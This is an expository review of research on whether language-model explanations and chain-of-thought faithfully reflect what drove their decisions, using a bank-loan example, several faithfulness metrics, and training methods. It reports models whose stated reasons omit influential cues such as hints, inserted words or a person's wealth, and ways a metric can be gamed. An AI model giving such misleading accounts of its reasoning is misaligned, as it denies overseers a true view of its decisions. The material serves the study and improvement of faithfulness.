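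1. The rationales describe the writer's reasons or the merits of the answer, not the model's computation.
2. Training rewards the model for writing similar text, whether or not that text is true of the model. People can't supply labels for faithfulness instead, because they don't know what the model's reasons are.
3. A model can learn to decide and learn to write rationales without using the same information for both. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, consider this feasible for a large network trained on the two tasks together.
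4. So when a model writes humanlike rationales, that is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

The first two premises are hard to dispute when the rationales come from people or from another model. The third is the crux because it is only a claim about what is possible. If networks rarely learn the two tasks separately, a good rationale is some evidence of faithfulness.

Suppose the bank's model decides correctly on nearly all applications, including unusual ones. It probably could not do so without using income and debts. If it does use them, a sentence about debt is true of the model as well as of the loan officer, even though the model learned to write such sentences by imitation. And since one network produces both the decision and the rationale, the easiest solution to learn may be to calculate the debt burden once and use it for both.

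The reply holds only if the model solves the task as people do. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't establish that, as the shortcuts in the entailment data showed. The reply also covers only the reasons the model shares with people. If debt accounts for most refusals and the surname decides a few borderline cases, a rationale about debt will be accurate for most applicants but misleading for the ones an auditor is looking for. An audit should therefore test whether the decision and the rationale draw on the same information.

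### Early tests

One early approach was to look for contradictions. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), Camburu and colleagues tested one of the explanation-first models they had trained on e-SNLI. Explanations in that dataset largely follow templates, so the researchers could mechanically turn an explanation into its opposite. They searched for a new second sentence that made the model write that opposite, counting only exact matches. From 9,824 test pairs, they found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct.

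Two contradictory statements can't both be true, but each could still accurately describe how the model chose its label. This model's label depends only on the explanation, so it may have relied on one statement in one case and on its opposite in the next. The result is better evidence that the model's reasoning is unreliable than that its explanations are unfaithful.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith addressed the third premise more directly. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model, to give an answer and then an explanation, and ran two tests of whether the outputs were connected.

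In the first test, the researchers added random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the network. If different mechanisms produced the answer and the explanation, one might break down before the other, but they broke down together. On one set of commonsense questions, both held up at low noise levels and collapsed at about the same higher level. The model was asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. At first, it answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation. At the higher noise level, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

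The second test checked whether the answer and the explanation relied on the same words. The researchers used the network's gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each input word would affect an output, to find the words that mattered most for the answer. They masked those words throughout the data and retrained the model. This hurt the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation likewise hurt the answers.

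This is evidence against the two tasks being entirely separate in these models. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Enough noise would also disable two unconnected systems, and the words important to each task may overlap only partly. For example, the bank's model would probably still pass if it used the debt figures for both the decision and the explanation but the surname only for the decision.

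The same study also tried to build in faithfulness by using two separate models, as in the explanation-first e-SNLI setup. Even with human-written rationales, a model that saw only the rationale did worse on commonsense questions than one that also saw the question, by about 6 points on one version of the dataset and 12 on another. People leave out of a rationale whatever the question already says, so a model that sees only the rationale is missing information.

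### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

An explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* if it names the factors that influenced the decision, and *causal faithfulness* if the decision depends on the reasoning written before it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, note that some researchers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, while others test whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

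Suppose the bank's model settles on a refusal as soon as it reads the debt figures, then writes several sentences about debt to explain it. The explanation has explanatory faithfulness because it correctly identifies debt as the reason, but it lacks causal faithfulness because the decision was fixed before the model began writing it.

Now suppose the surname makes the model write a harsher assessment, which treats seven months in a job as a grave concern, and the model then declines because of that assessment. The decision does depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentions the surname, so a reader would not learn that it had any influence.

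An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, though it may name the factors that influenced the answer. Tests of explanatory faithfulness usually change the input, for instance by inserting a word, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Tests of causal faithfulness change the written reasoning and keep the input the same.

Many of the causal tests go back to a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. In *early answering*, the researcher cuts the reasoning off after each step and asks for the answer. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the factorial 5!. The model first writes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and then multiplies. If it can give the answer 120 only after the multiplication step, the answer probably depends on the written steps. If it can give 120 after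 the first step, it didn't need the later ones.

To get a score, Ley and colleagues plot the probability of the final answer against the fraction of the reasoning shown, and take the area above the curve. In other words:

score = 1 − average probability of the final answer across the cut-off points

If the bank's model gives "decline" a probability of 0.95 before any reasoning and keeps it there, the score is 0.05. If the probability rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1, the score is 0.25.

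Other tests corrupt the reasoning by adding a mistake or replacing steps with filler such as a row of dots. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. Paraphrasing the reasoning, however, shouldn't change the answer. If it does, the answer may have depended on the wording rather than the argument.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the reasoning is unfaithful. Ley and colleagues found that GPT-4 did equally well with and without written reasoning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so its score was low by definition. Its reasoning might still have been an accurate account of why it chose its answers. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will keep its answer, and the test will count that answer as independent of the reasoning.

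### What fine-tuning does to causal faithfulness

Two studies from 2024 measured how fine-tuning changes these scores. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and math questions. They trained on answers without reasoning, except for GSM8K, where accuracy improved only when they included the reasoning steps. They then cut off, replaced or paraphrased parts of each model's reasoning.

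After training on commonsense questions or one of the medical sets, the Llama model gave the same answer more often when its reasoning was incomplete, so its answers depended less on the reasoning than before. In one example, a fine-tuned model answering a question about a man's painful eye repeated nearly the same sentence about his symptoms at step after step, so its answer could hardly depend on that reasoning. Training changed GPT-4 little, but its answers had already depended little on its reasoning, at least outside math.

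Lobo and colleagues mostly studied training on answers alone. The Llama model they fine-tuned on GSM8K with reasoning steps kept more of its causal faithfulness than those fine-tuned on the medical and commonsense datasets. The reasoning steps or the subject matter might explain the difference, since the study did not vary the two separately.

Ley's group tried to raise the score by having models generate reasoning for the training questions, then fine-tuning on the examples with the highest early-answering scores. For GPT-3.5 on a set of logic questions, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51. But training on all the generated reasoning, without selecting for faithfulness, raised it to 0.49, so the selection added almost nothing. The score did not clearly improve on algebra problems. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct increased its causal faithfulness on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy dropped by about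 20 percent. The group also tried putting faithful examples in the prompt and editing the network's activations, and concluded that none of the three approaches worked consistently.

A later method trains on disrupted reasoning. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, take a model's reasoning, replace one step with an irrelevant fact written in the same style, and let the model continue from there. They score the step by how much less likely the original answer becomes:

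score = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | disrupted reasoning)

A score of 3 means the answer has become about 20 times less likely. The researchers keep cases with scores from 0.5 to 8, because the model usually ignored or corrected the disruption below 0.5 and the text was mostly incoherent above 8. They then fine-tune the model on what it wrote after the disrupted step, to teach it to let each step affect what follows. They also train it on correct answers to protect accuracy.

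The comparison model learned from final answers alone. StrategyQA, in the table below, consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

| Model and test | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
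| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

The score rose in every case, and so did two other measures that the method doesn't train for directly, one based on truncation. The increases range from 48 to 1,722 percent, but the largest starts from a score of 0.03, so the percentages are not very informative. Some of the gain may also come from the choice of comparison, because Lobo and colleagues found that training on answers alone can weaken the dependence on reasoning.

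Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Mistral's drop from 50 to 41 percent on GSM8K, where the error ranges don't overlap. The trade-off became severe when they left out the training on correct answers. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K rose to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39 percent.

The low starting scores on StrategyQA may matter most for a bank, because a loan decision, like a StrategyQA question, has two possible answers. Before LIFT, replacing a step in the reasoning reduced the probability of the original answer by less than 10 percent on average, so the answer depended little on the written reasoning.

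One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the music is energetic and funerals are somber, so the combination would be unusual. Every step scored zero. After LIFT, it wrote almost the same argument, but the steps averaged about 3, a difference a reader couldn't have seen in the text.

But more dependence isn't always better. A careful reasoner should ignore an irrelevant fact in the middle of an argument, but LIFT trains the model to be thrown off by it. The written reasoning of the bank's model would have more influence on its decisions, so one bad sentence could do more damage.

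Liu, Zhang and Lei examined what each reasoning step depends on, as well as what the final answer depends on. They had a capable language model identify which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. They then measured unfaithfulness as the share of the tested model's prediction of each step that drew on the rest of the preceding reasoning instead of those supporting steps. As a check, they gave a model the answer it had originally reached, told it that an expert endorsed that answer, and forbade it to mention this. On the MATH benchmark, unfaithfulness at the final answer rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent.

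They also measured what happens when a model trains on its own correct solutions, the generate-and-filter approach familiar from STaR. This training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH from 75.7 to 78.2 percent, but it also raised measured unfaithfulness across the whole response from 17.3 to 19.8 percent. On a harder math test, unfaithfulness barely changed.

Their remedy adds a second term to the training objective, with a weight α:

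(1 − α) × log p(step | everything before it) + α × log p(step | its supporting steps)

The second term rewards the model for making each step predictable from the steps that justify it. On its own, the term had almost no effect, leaving unfaithfulness on MATH at 19.7 percent. When Liu and colleagues also removed steps that didn't lead to the answer, unfaithfulness fell to 18.3 percent, still no better than before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the gains in faithfulness are modest. Accuracy did not fall, which compares well with the earlier attempts.

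### Are these only tests of self-consistency?

All of these training results rely on tests that compare a model's outputs with each other. Parcalabescu and Frank objected in 2024 that such behavioral tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. Two networks could respond identically to every truncated or corrupted text while computing their answers differently. They would get the same score, although the same explanation might be accurate for only one of them.

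This gap would close if two models made the same decisions only when they reasoned in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified this assumption. They say that existing tests rely on it, but they do not defend it themselves. The assumption is strong, because different calculations often give the same result.

The objection is correct about what the tests observe, but it matters less when a test gives a negative result. If a model's stated reason for a decision is the debts, but clearing the debts never changes the decision, the explanation is wrong regardless of what happens inside the network. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, so these tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful.

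Another reply is that many questions people ask about a decision are about the model's behavior. Anna Kovacs might want to know whether the bank would have approved her loan if she had a different surname or smaller debts. Changing the application and running the model again answers that directly, and two networks that respond identically to every such change are equivalent for her purposes. But nobody can test every change, and two models that agree on all the tested inputs may differ on others. Evidence from a network's activations can help with the untested cases.

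Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, go further and make consistency the goal. They point out that standard training scores each response separately, so it can't penalize a model whose individual answers look fine but are inconsistent with each other. They propose training the model to maximize the expected value of a function that scores several responses jointly, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One of the responses can be the model's description of its own behavior. On this view, a faithful self-description is one that agrees with what the model does.

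This turns the objection into a training target, but consistency alone is a weak standard. A model that approved every application and reported doing so would be consistent, so Pres and colleagues would keep an ordinary training objective as well. They also distinguish between changing the description to fit the behavior and changing the behavior to fit the description. If the bank's model cites only debt but also reacts to surnames, changing the description would teach it to report the influence of surnames, while changing the behavior would teach it to stop reacting to them.

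## Measuring whether an explanation names what moved the decision

Testing whether an explanation names what influenced a decision requires knowing at least one thing that influenced it, and nobody can reliably identify that by inspecting a large network. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by inserting a word into the input and running the model again. If the decision changes, the word influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that word.

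### One insertion, step by step

1. Give the model the original input and record its decision.
2. Insert a word, such as an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb.
3. Run the model on the changed input in a fresh context, where it can't see the original, and record the new decision and the new explanation.
4. Note the word's *influence*: did the decision change?
5. Note its *mention*: does the new explanation contain the word?

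In Anna Kovacs's application, a tester might insert "permanent" before "job". If the model now approves the loan, its explanation should mention that the job is permanent.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labeling sentence pairs from e-SNLI. In one pair, the first sentence says a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behavior, and the second says she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 100 percent. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", it gave "contradiction" 97.2 percent. The explanation mentioned this influential word, saying that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the trip.

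In the other pair, the first sentence describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the second says the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8 percent on "neutral", because he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model put 93.8 percent on "entailment". It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention "greyish". A person reading that explanation would find nothing wrong with it and would be unlikely to check whether the building's color had mattered.

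### From the Counterfactual Test to phi-CCT

The original version is the *Counterfactual Test* (CT). It looks only at insertions that changed the decision and asks how often the explanation mentions them:

CT faithfulness = influential insertions mentioned / all influential insertions

Atanasova's group ran the insertion test on T5-Base models that they had fine-tuned on human explanations. With the worst model on each of three datasets, they could change the answer for 37 to 59 percent of the test examples by inserting words that the explanation didn't mention. These figures depend partly on how hard they searched, since trying more words would turn up more failures, and the researchers warn against reading them as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They also compared four designs, which varied in whether the explanation depended on the answer and whether one network or two produced the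 answer and explanation. None was consistently more faithful than the others.

A model can get a perfect score on the CT by repeating its whole input as its "explanation", because this mentions every inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found a milder form of this problem in practice. They had Llama-2-70B explain its answers to e-SNLI and to ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five options. The ECQA explanations scored as more faithful on the CT, omitting 24 percent of the influential words, compared with 29 percent for e-SNLI. But the ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

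The CT also treats influence as all or nothing. A word that raises an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can change the decision and so count as influential, while a word that raises it from 1 to 49 percent may not count, despite its much larger effect.

The *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT), from the same 2024 paper, addresses both problems. It measures influence by the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

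TVD = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

The total variation distance (TVD) is 0.97 for "exultantly" and 0.94 for "greyish". The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive only if explanations tend to mention the more influential words more often. Llama-2-70B scored 0.41 on e-SNLI and 0.08 on ECQA, which reverses the Counterfactual Test's (CT's) ranking of the two datasets.

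However, companies don't always reveal their models' probabilities, so the 2025 study introduced *phi-CCT*, which replaces TVD with a yes-or-no measure of whether the model's top answer changed. This brings back the 49-to-51 problem, but such cases are rare, and phi-CCT accounts for 92 percent of the variation in CCT across the study's settings, compared with 9 percent for the original CT. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had seen the use of probabilities as an advantage of the CCT, but in aggregate the probabilities seem to add little.

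Siegel and colleagues also defined how easily such a measure can be gamed, as the best score a model can get when its mentions are statistically independent of influence, so that its explanations carry no information about what mattered. With unlimited data, such a model can get a perfect 1 on the CT but only 0 on the CCT or phi-CCT. The CCT and phi-CCT therefore rule out the simplest tricks, but a model could still learn to discuss only adjectives and adverbs because those are the words the testers insert. This risk matters more now that Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, have trained models with a reward derived from phi-CCT.

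### A worked example, and F-AUROC

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions in loan applications and gets these counts:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision changed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Decision did not change | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The *hit rate* is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, here 60 percent, which is also the CT score. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of uninfluential words that they mention, here 20 percent. For a two-by-two table, the correlation is

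phi-CCT = (60 × 720 − 180 × 40) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) = 0.28

If the tester had picked words that matter more often, so that 500 of the 1,000 changed the decision, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, phi-CCT would be 0.41. The model would be no better at mentioning the right words, but a word it mentioned would be more likely to have mattered. In the first set, 60 of the 240 mentioned words mattered, and in this one 300 of 400 would.

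So phi-CCT depends partly on which words the tester inserts, and the effect can be large. In ComVE, a dataset in which the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, only 1.4 percent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. With so few changed answers, the hit and false-alarm rates above would give a phi-CCT of 0.12.

*F-AUROC* removes this dependence. The tester asks the model for explanations of several lengths and plots each length as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical one. Two more points stand for saying nothing (0, 0) and repeating everything (1, 1). The score is the area under the outer boundary of the points, so 0.5 means the mentions are uninformative and 1 means they are perfect. With a single length, it simplifies to

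F-AUROC = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This is 0.70 in both versions of the example, because neither rate depends on how many insertions mattered.

The measures can also rank styles of explanation differently. For example, if the bank asked the same model to be brief, its hit rate might drop to 30 percent and its false-alarm rate to 4 percent.

| Explanations | phi-CCT, 10% of insertions matter | phi-CCT, 50% matter | F-AUROC |
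| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuller | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Brief | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Both lengths combined | – | – | 0.72 |

Short explanations score better when few words influence the decision, because there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a hit. If half of the words matter, omissions lower the score more. A model scores higher on F-AUROC if it can give both short explanations and fuller ones.

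The CT is still in use despite its loophole. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) evaluates explanations by the CT's unfaithfulness rate, with 20 insertions per example. Judged by that rate alone, a method could appear to improve faithfulness just by making explanations longer.

### Seventy-five models

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families. Of these, 34 were pretrained, meaning they only continue text, and 41 were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The open models ranged from half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters. For each dataset (e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE), the researchers had a language model judge how natural the text sounded after each insertion, kept only the top 5 percent, and tested 20,000 of those insertions.

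Each instruction-tuned model ran under 20 prompt settings. The settings varied whether the model answered or explained first, whether its examples included explanations written by people or only answers, and whether it got no instruction about length or one of four, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures rose with task accuracy, F-AUROC most consistently. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had better combinations of hits and false alarms, whereas an instruction about length mostly raised or lowered both together. Qwen2.5-72B seemed more faithful by both CCT and phi-CCT when asked to be concise, but the researchers attribute this to the effect in the table above, since few of the insertions had any influence.

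The 2024 study had already suggested a similar, though uneven, trend across fewer models. On e-SNLI, when Llama-2 gave its answer before its explanation, its CCT was 0.25 at 7 billion parameters, 0.23 at 13 billion and 0.41 at 70 billion.

### Imitating people's explanations

An appendix to the 2025 study describes a nearly direct test of how human rationales affect a model's explanations. The pretrained models were prompted with ten examples containing human explanations, which they imitated, while the instruction-tuned models could explain in their own way. If imitation only makes explanations plausible, the imitated explanations should score clearly worse than those from the instruction-tuned models.

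Neither the imitated explanations nor those from instruction-tuned models consistently had the higher phi-CCT. The imitated explanations scored higher on e-SNLI, and the instruction-tuned models did better on ECQA. The hit and false-alarm rates help explain this, since imitation lowered both on e-SNLI and ComVE and raised both on ECQA. Length followed the same pattern. The human explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE are shorter than what instruction-tuned models write by default, those in ECQA are longer, and the pretrained models closely matched these human lengths.

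Instruction tuning changes more about a model than its explanations, so this comparison alone could mislead. But the researchers also gave human examples to the instruction-tuned models, and the results fell in between. The human explanations seem to have taught the models how much to say, with little effect on how well they picked out what mattered. A bank that trained its model on one-line notes from loan officers would probably get explanations that name fewer factors, relevant or not. (That is an extrapolation, because these models learned from examples in a prompt and not from fine-tuning.)

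The result doesn't refute the imitation argument. Siegel's group point out that a competent model could score well just by solving these problems the way people do. They propose testing this on tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, using insertions that affect only some of them. Loan decisions might suit such a test, because a bank can refuse the same applicant for her debts or for her short time in the job.

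### What the test misses

The test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so it doesn't cover names, numbers or most of what a loan application contains. Random words can also produce odd text. In ComVE, one added word can make both sentences sensible or both absurd, and then the question no longer has a right answer.

Changing one word at a time also misses reasons that overlap. If Anna Kovacs's debts are enough for a refusal, inserting "temporary" before "job" won't change the decision. An explanation that mentions the temporary job then counts as a false alarm, even if the job alone would have been enough. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing a single factor can't show whether an explanation captures how factors combine. They use real cases that differ in up to two features.

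It is hard to detect whether an explanation mentions the inserted word. Siegel's group search for the word or another form of it, which misses synonyms. The search also counts "the color of the building is irrelevant" as a mention if "color" was the inserted word. They tried using a language model as the judge, but early results suggested that it would introduce other errors. The choice of method can greatly affect the measured faithfulness rate. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

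In the "greyish" case, the word may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the scene, and the model may then really have relied on the sweeping. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but hold that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because inserting it changed the decision. That standard is reasonable if the reader wants to know what would change the decision, but it is demanding. The model receives only the changed text, so to cite "greyish" for the right reason, it would have to predict that its answer would have been different without the word.

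*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tested popular measures on models whose knowledge the researchers had edited, and found shortcomings in the measures. It recommends exploring continuous measures of influence like the CCT's, so it isn't settled whether to drop probabilities.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Later work only partly supports the trend with size. The clearest support comes from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), in which ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models classified a text and then edited it to try to change their own classification. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This rise may partly reflect skill at the task, since an edit that turns a positive film review into a negative one should change any competent model's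 answer.

Mayne's group measured *simulatability*, or how well a reader given the explanation can predict the model's decision on a changed input. Their readers were five other language models. Larger models gave more useful explanations among the six Qwen 3 models, and tended to in the Gemma 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. The rate of explanations that led all five readers to the wrong prediction fell from 15.1 percent in the smallest Qwen 3 model to 7.4 percent in the 32-billion-parameter one. Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate (7.8 percent) than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (5.8 percent). Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops helping beyond a modest level of capability.

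Studies that use cues, such as a hint that an expert favors option B, found even less of a trend with model size. Young tested 12 open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and counted how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and model family and training method predicted them better than size did. This measure is a hit rate without a matching false-alarm rate, so it has the same weakness as the CT.

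Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, counted both kinds of error. Another language model read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would change without the cue. They scored these predictions with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Before training for faithfulness, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both scored 35 percent. A monitor that raised no false alarms would get that score by catching only about one influenced answer in eight. The larger model improved more with training, reaching 70 percent, while the smaller one reached 61.

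In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend. They changed whole concepts in the questions, such as a person's wealth, and correlated each concept's effect on the model's answer with how often explanations cited it. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With only 30 questions, the margins of error overlap heavily, so the ranking is weak evidence.

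In one of their cases, a question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. The models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The information about wealth had made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations left it out. This pattern was stronger in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5.

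These studies use different models and measures, so their disagreement can't be confidently attributed to a single cause, but the kind of influence probably matters. The words inserted in Siegel's study are ordinary descriptions that fit easily into a sensible explanation. An expert's hint or a person's wealth is harder to include because a good justification wouldn't rely on it. Siegel's group warned that their tasks involve little conflict between plausibility and faithfulness, so the trend they found may not extend to an influence like Anna Kovacs's surname.

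## Training models to state what influenced them

Ordinary training rationales don't record what influenced the model. Newer methods base their training targets on the model's own behavior. Researchers run the model on an input and on a changed copy, check whether the decision changes, and train the model to give explanations that agree with the result.

The bank would run the model on Anna Kovacs's application twice, once with her surname and once with another. If the decision changed, the bank would train the model to mention the surname in its rationale, even though no loan officer would write such a reason. If the decision stayed the same, the model should learn to leave the surname out.

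The bank could not reuse these explanations for a different model, because a word that affects one model's output may not affect another's. The explanations can also become inaccurate during training, since training changes the model they describe.

### Erasing words one at a time

The simplest version uses explanations of a single word. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, worked with Tulu-2, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They blanked out each word w of an input x in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's predicted label ŷ fell:

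influence of w = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w blanked out)

The word with the largest drop became the basis of the training explanation. Suppose the model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, and "hate" has the largest drop. An *attribution* explanation is just that word. A *redaction* explanation is the sentence with "hate" blanked out. A *counterfactual* explanation replaces "hate" with a word that should change the label, giving "I love waking up early".

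To test an explanation, the researchers edited the input as the explanation indicated and reran the model in a separate session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. They trained separate models for each style on tweet sentiment, entailment and news topics. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations before and after training.

| Model and task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
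| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, sentiment | 12 → 30 | 10 → 27 | 17 → 24 |
| 7B, entailment | 20 → 46 | 24 → 36 | 8 → 17 |
| 7B, news topics | 25 → 20 | 24 → 32 | 9 → 25 |
| 13B, sentiment | 14 → 26 | 11 → 20 | 30 → 60 |
| 13B, entailment | 18 → 30 | 32 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| 13B, news topics | 19 → 28 | 15 → 27 | 5 → 42 |

The score rose in 15 of the 18 cases. Training on the correct labels alone mostly left it about the same or lowered it, so the rise came from the explanations.

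Most of the scores are still low, partly because the targets were poor. On the sentiment task, the constructed explanations used as targets changed the label only 30 to 44 percent of the time. Often no single word determines the label, and where reasons overlap, this test too can count a good explanation as unfaithful.

In Doi and colleagues' results, training on attribution explanations also cut accuracy on news topics by about 22 points in both models, though they report no significant drop. A one-word edit may more easily change the label a model gives when the model has become less confident in its labels, so some of the higher scores may reflect changed decisions rather than better explanations.

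Training transferred better between explanation styles than to new tasks. Models trained only to name the important word for sentiment also got better at blanking it out and at replacing it. On new tasks, the 13B model trained this way gained 7 points on entailment and 4 on news topics, but training to blank out or replace the word did not transfer reliably.

The researchers looked at which words the trained model chose, to see if it had just memorized a trick. Its answers often included words like "not" and "hate" for sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. They take this variety as a sign of a more general ability. But that ability would be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, because a person guessing at the important words would pick much the same ones.

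### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah and colleagues trained models to write full explanations. They either inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, as in Siegel's tests, or added an opinion in favor of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations, then tested them on new examples of both and on two new tasks, ComVE and StrategyQA.

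The researchers first used supervised training to teach the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion in its input had changed its decision. The correlation between its predictions and the truth rose from near zero to about 0.66 in the best case, but stayed below 0.14 on the new tasks. But when these models explained their decisions, they still left out the influential insertions, often with a generic remark that the word had no effect.

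The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves:

1. Record, before training, whether each insertion changes the model's decision.
2. Give the model the changed input and its decision, and have it write 16 explanations.
3. Search each explanation for the inserted text.
4. Give a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an influential insertion or omits an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise.

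This reward stands in for phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, which can't score a single explanation because it is calculated over many examples. The table shows phi-CCT before and after training, with each model tested on the kind of insertion it trained on.

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
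| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar tasks are large. The 0.69 on new tasks is the paper's most striking result, but it comes from one model and one kind of insertion. With random words as the insertion, almost none of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

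Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. It was largest in Llama, where phi-CCT rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Cheah and colleagues describe this as the result of training on random words and testing on opinions, and find it interesting because the two look so different. In their results table, however, the 0.18 is for a model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and the score in the direction they describe is only 0.06. Qwen showed no such transfer on the familiar tasks.

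The researchers tried to rule out ways a model could earn this reward without becoming more faithful. They balanced the data so that half the insertions were influential, so always or never mentioning the insertion earns an average reward of only 0.5. They also checked whether the model was copying large parts of the prompt to include the right word, and found no significant increase in copying. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, which gives the reader less information. The researchers read the shortening as caution, since a short explanation is less likely to include an uninfluential word by accident.

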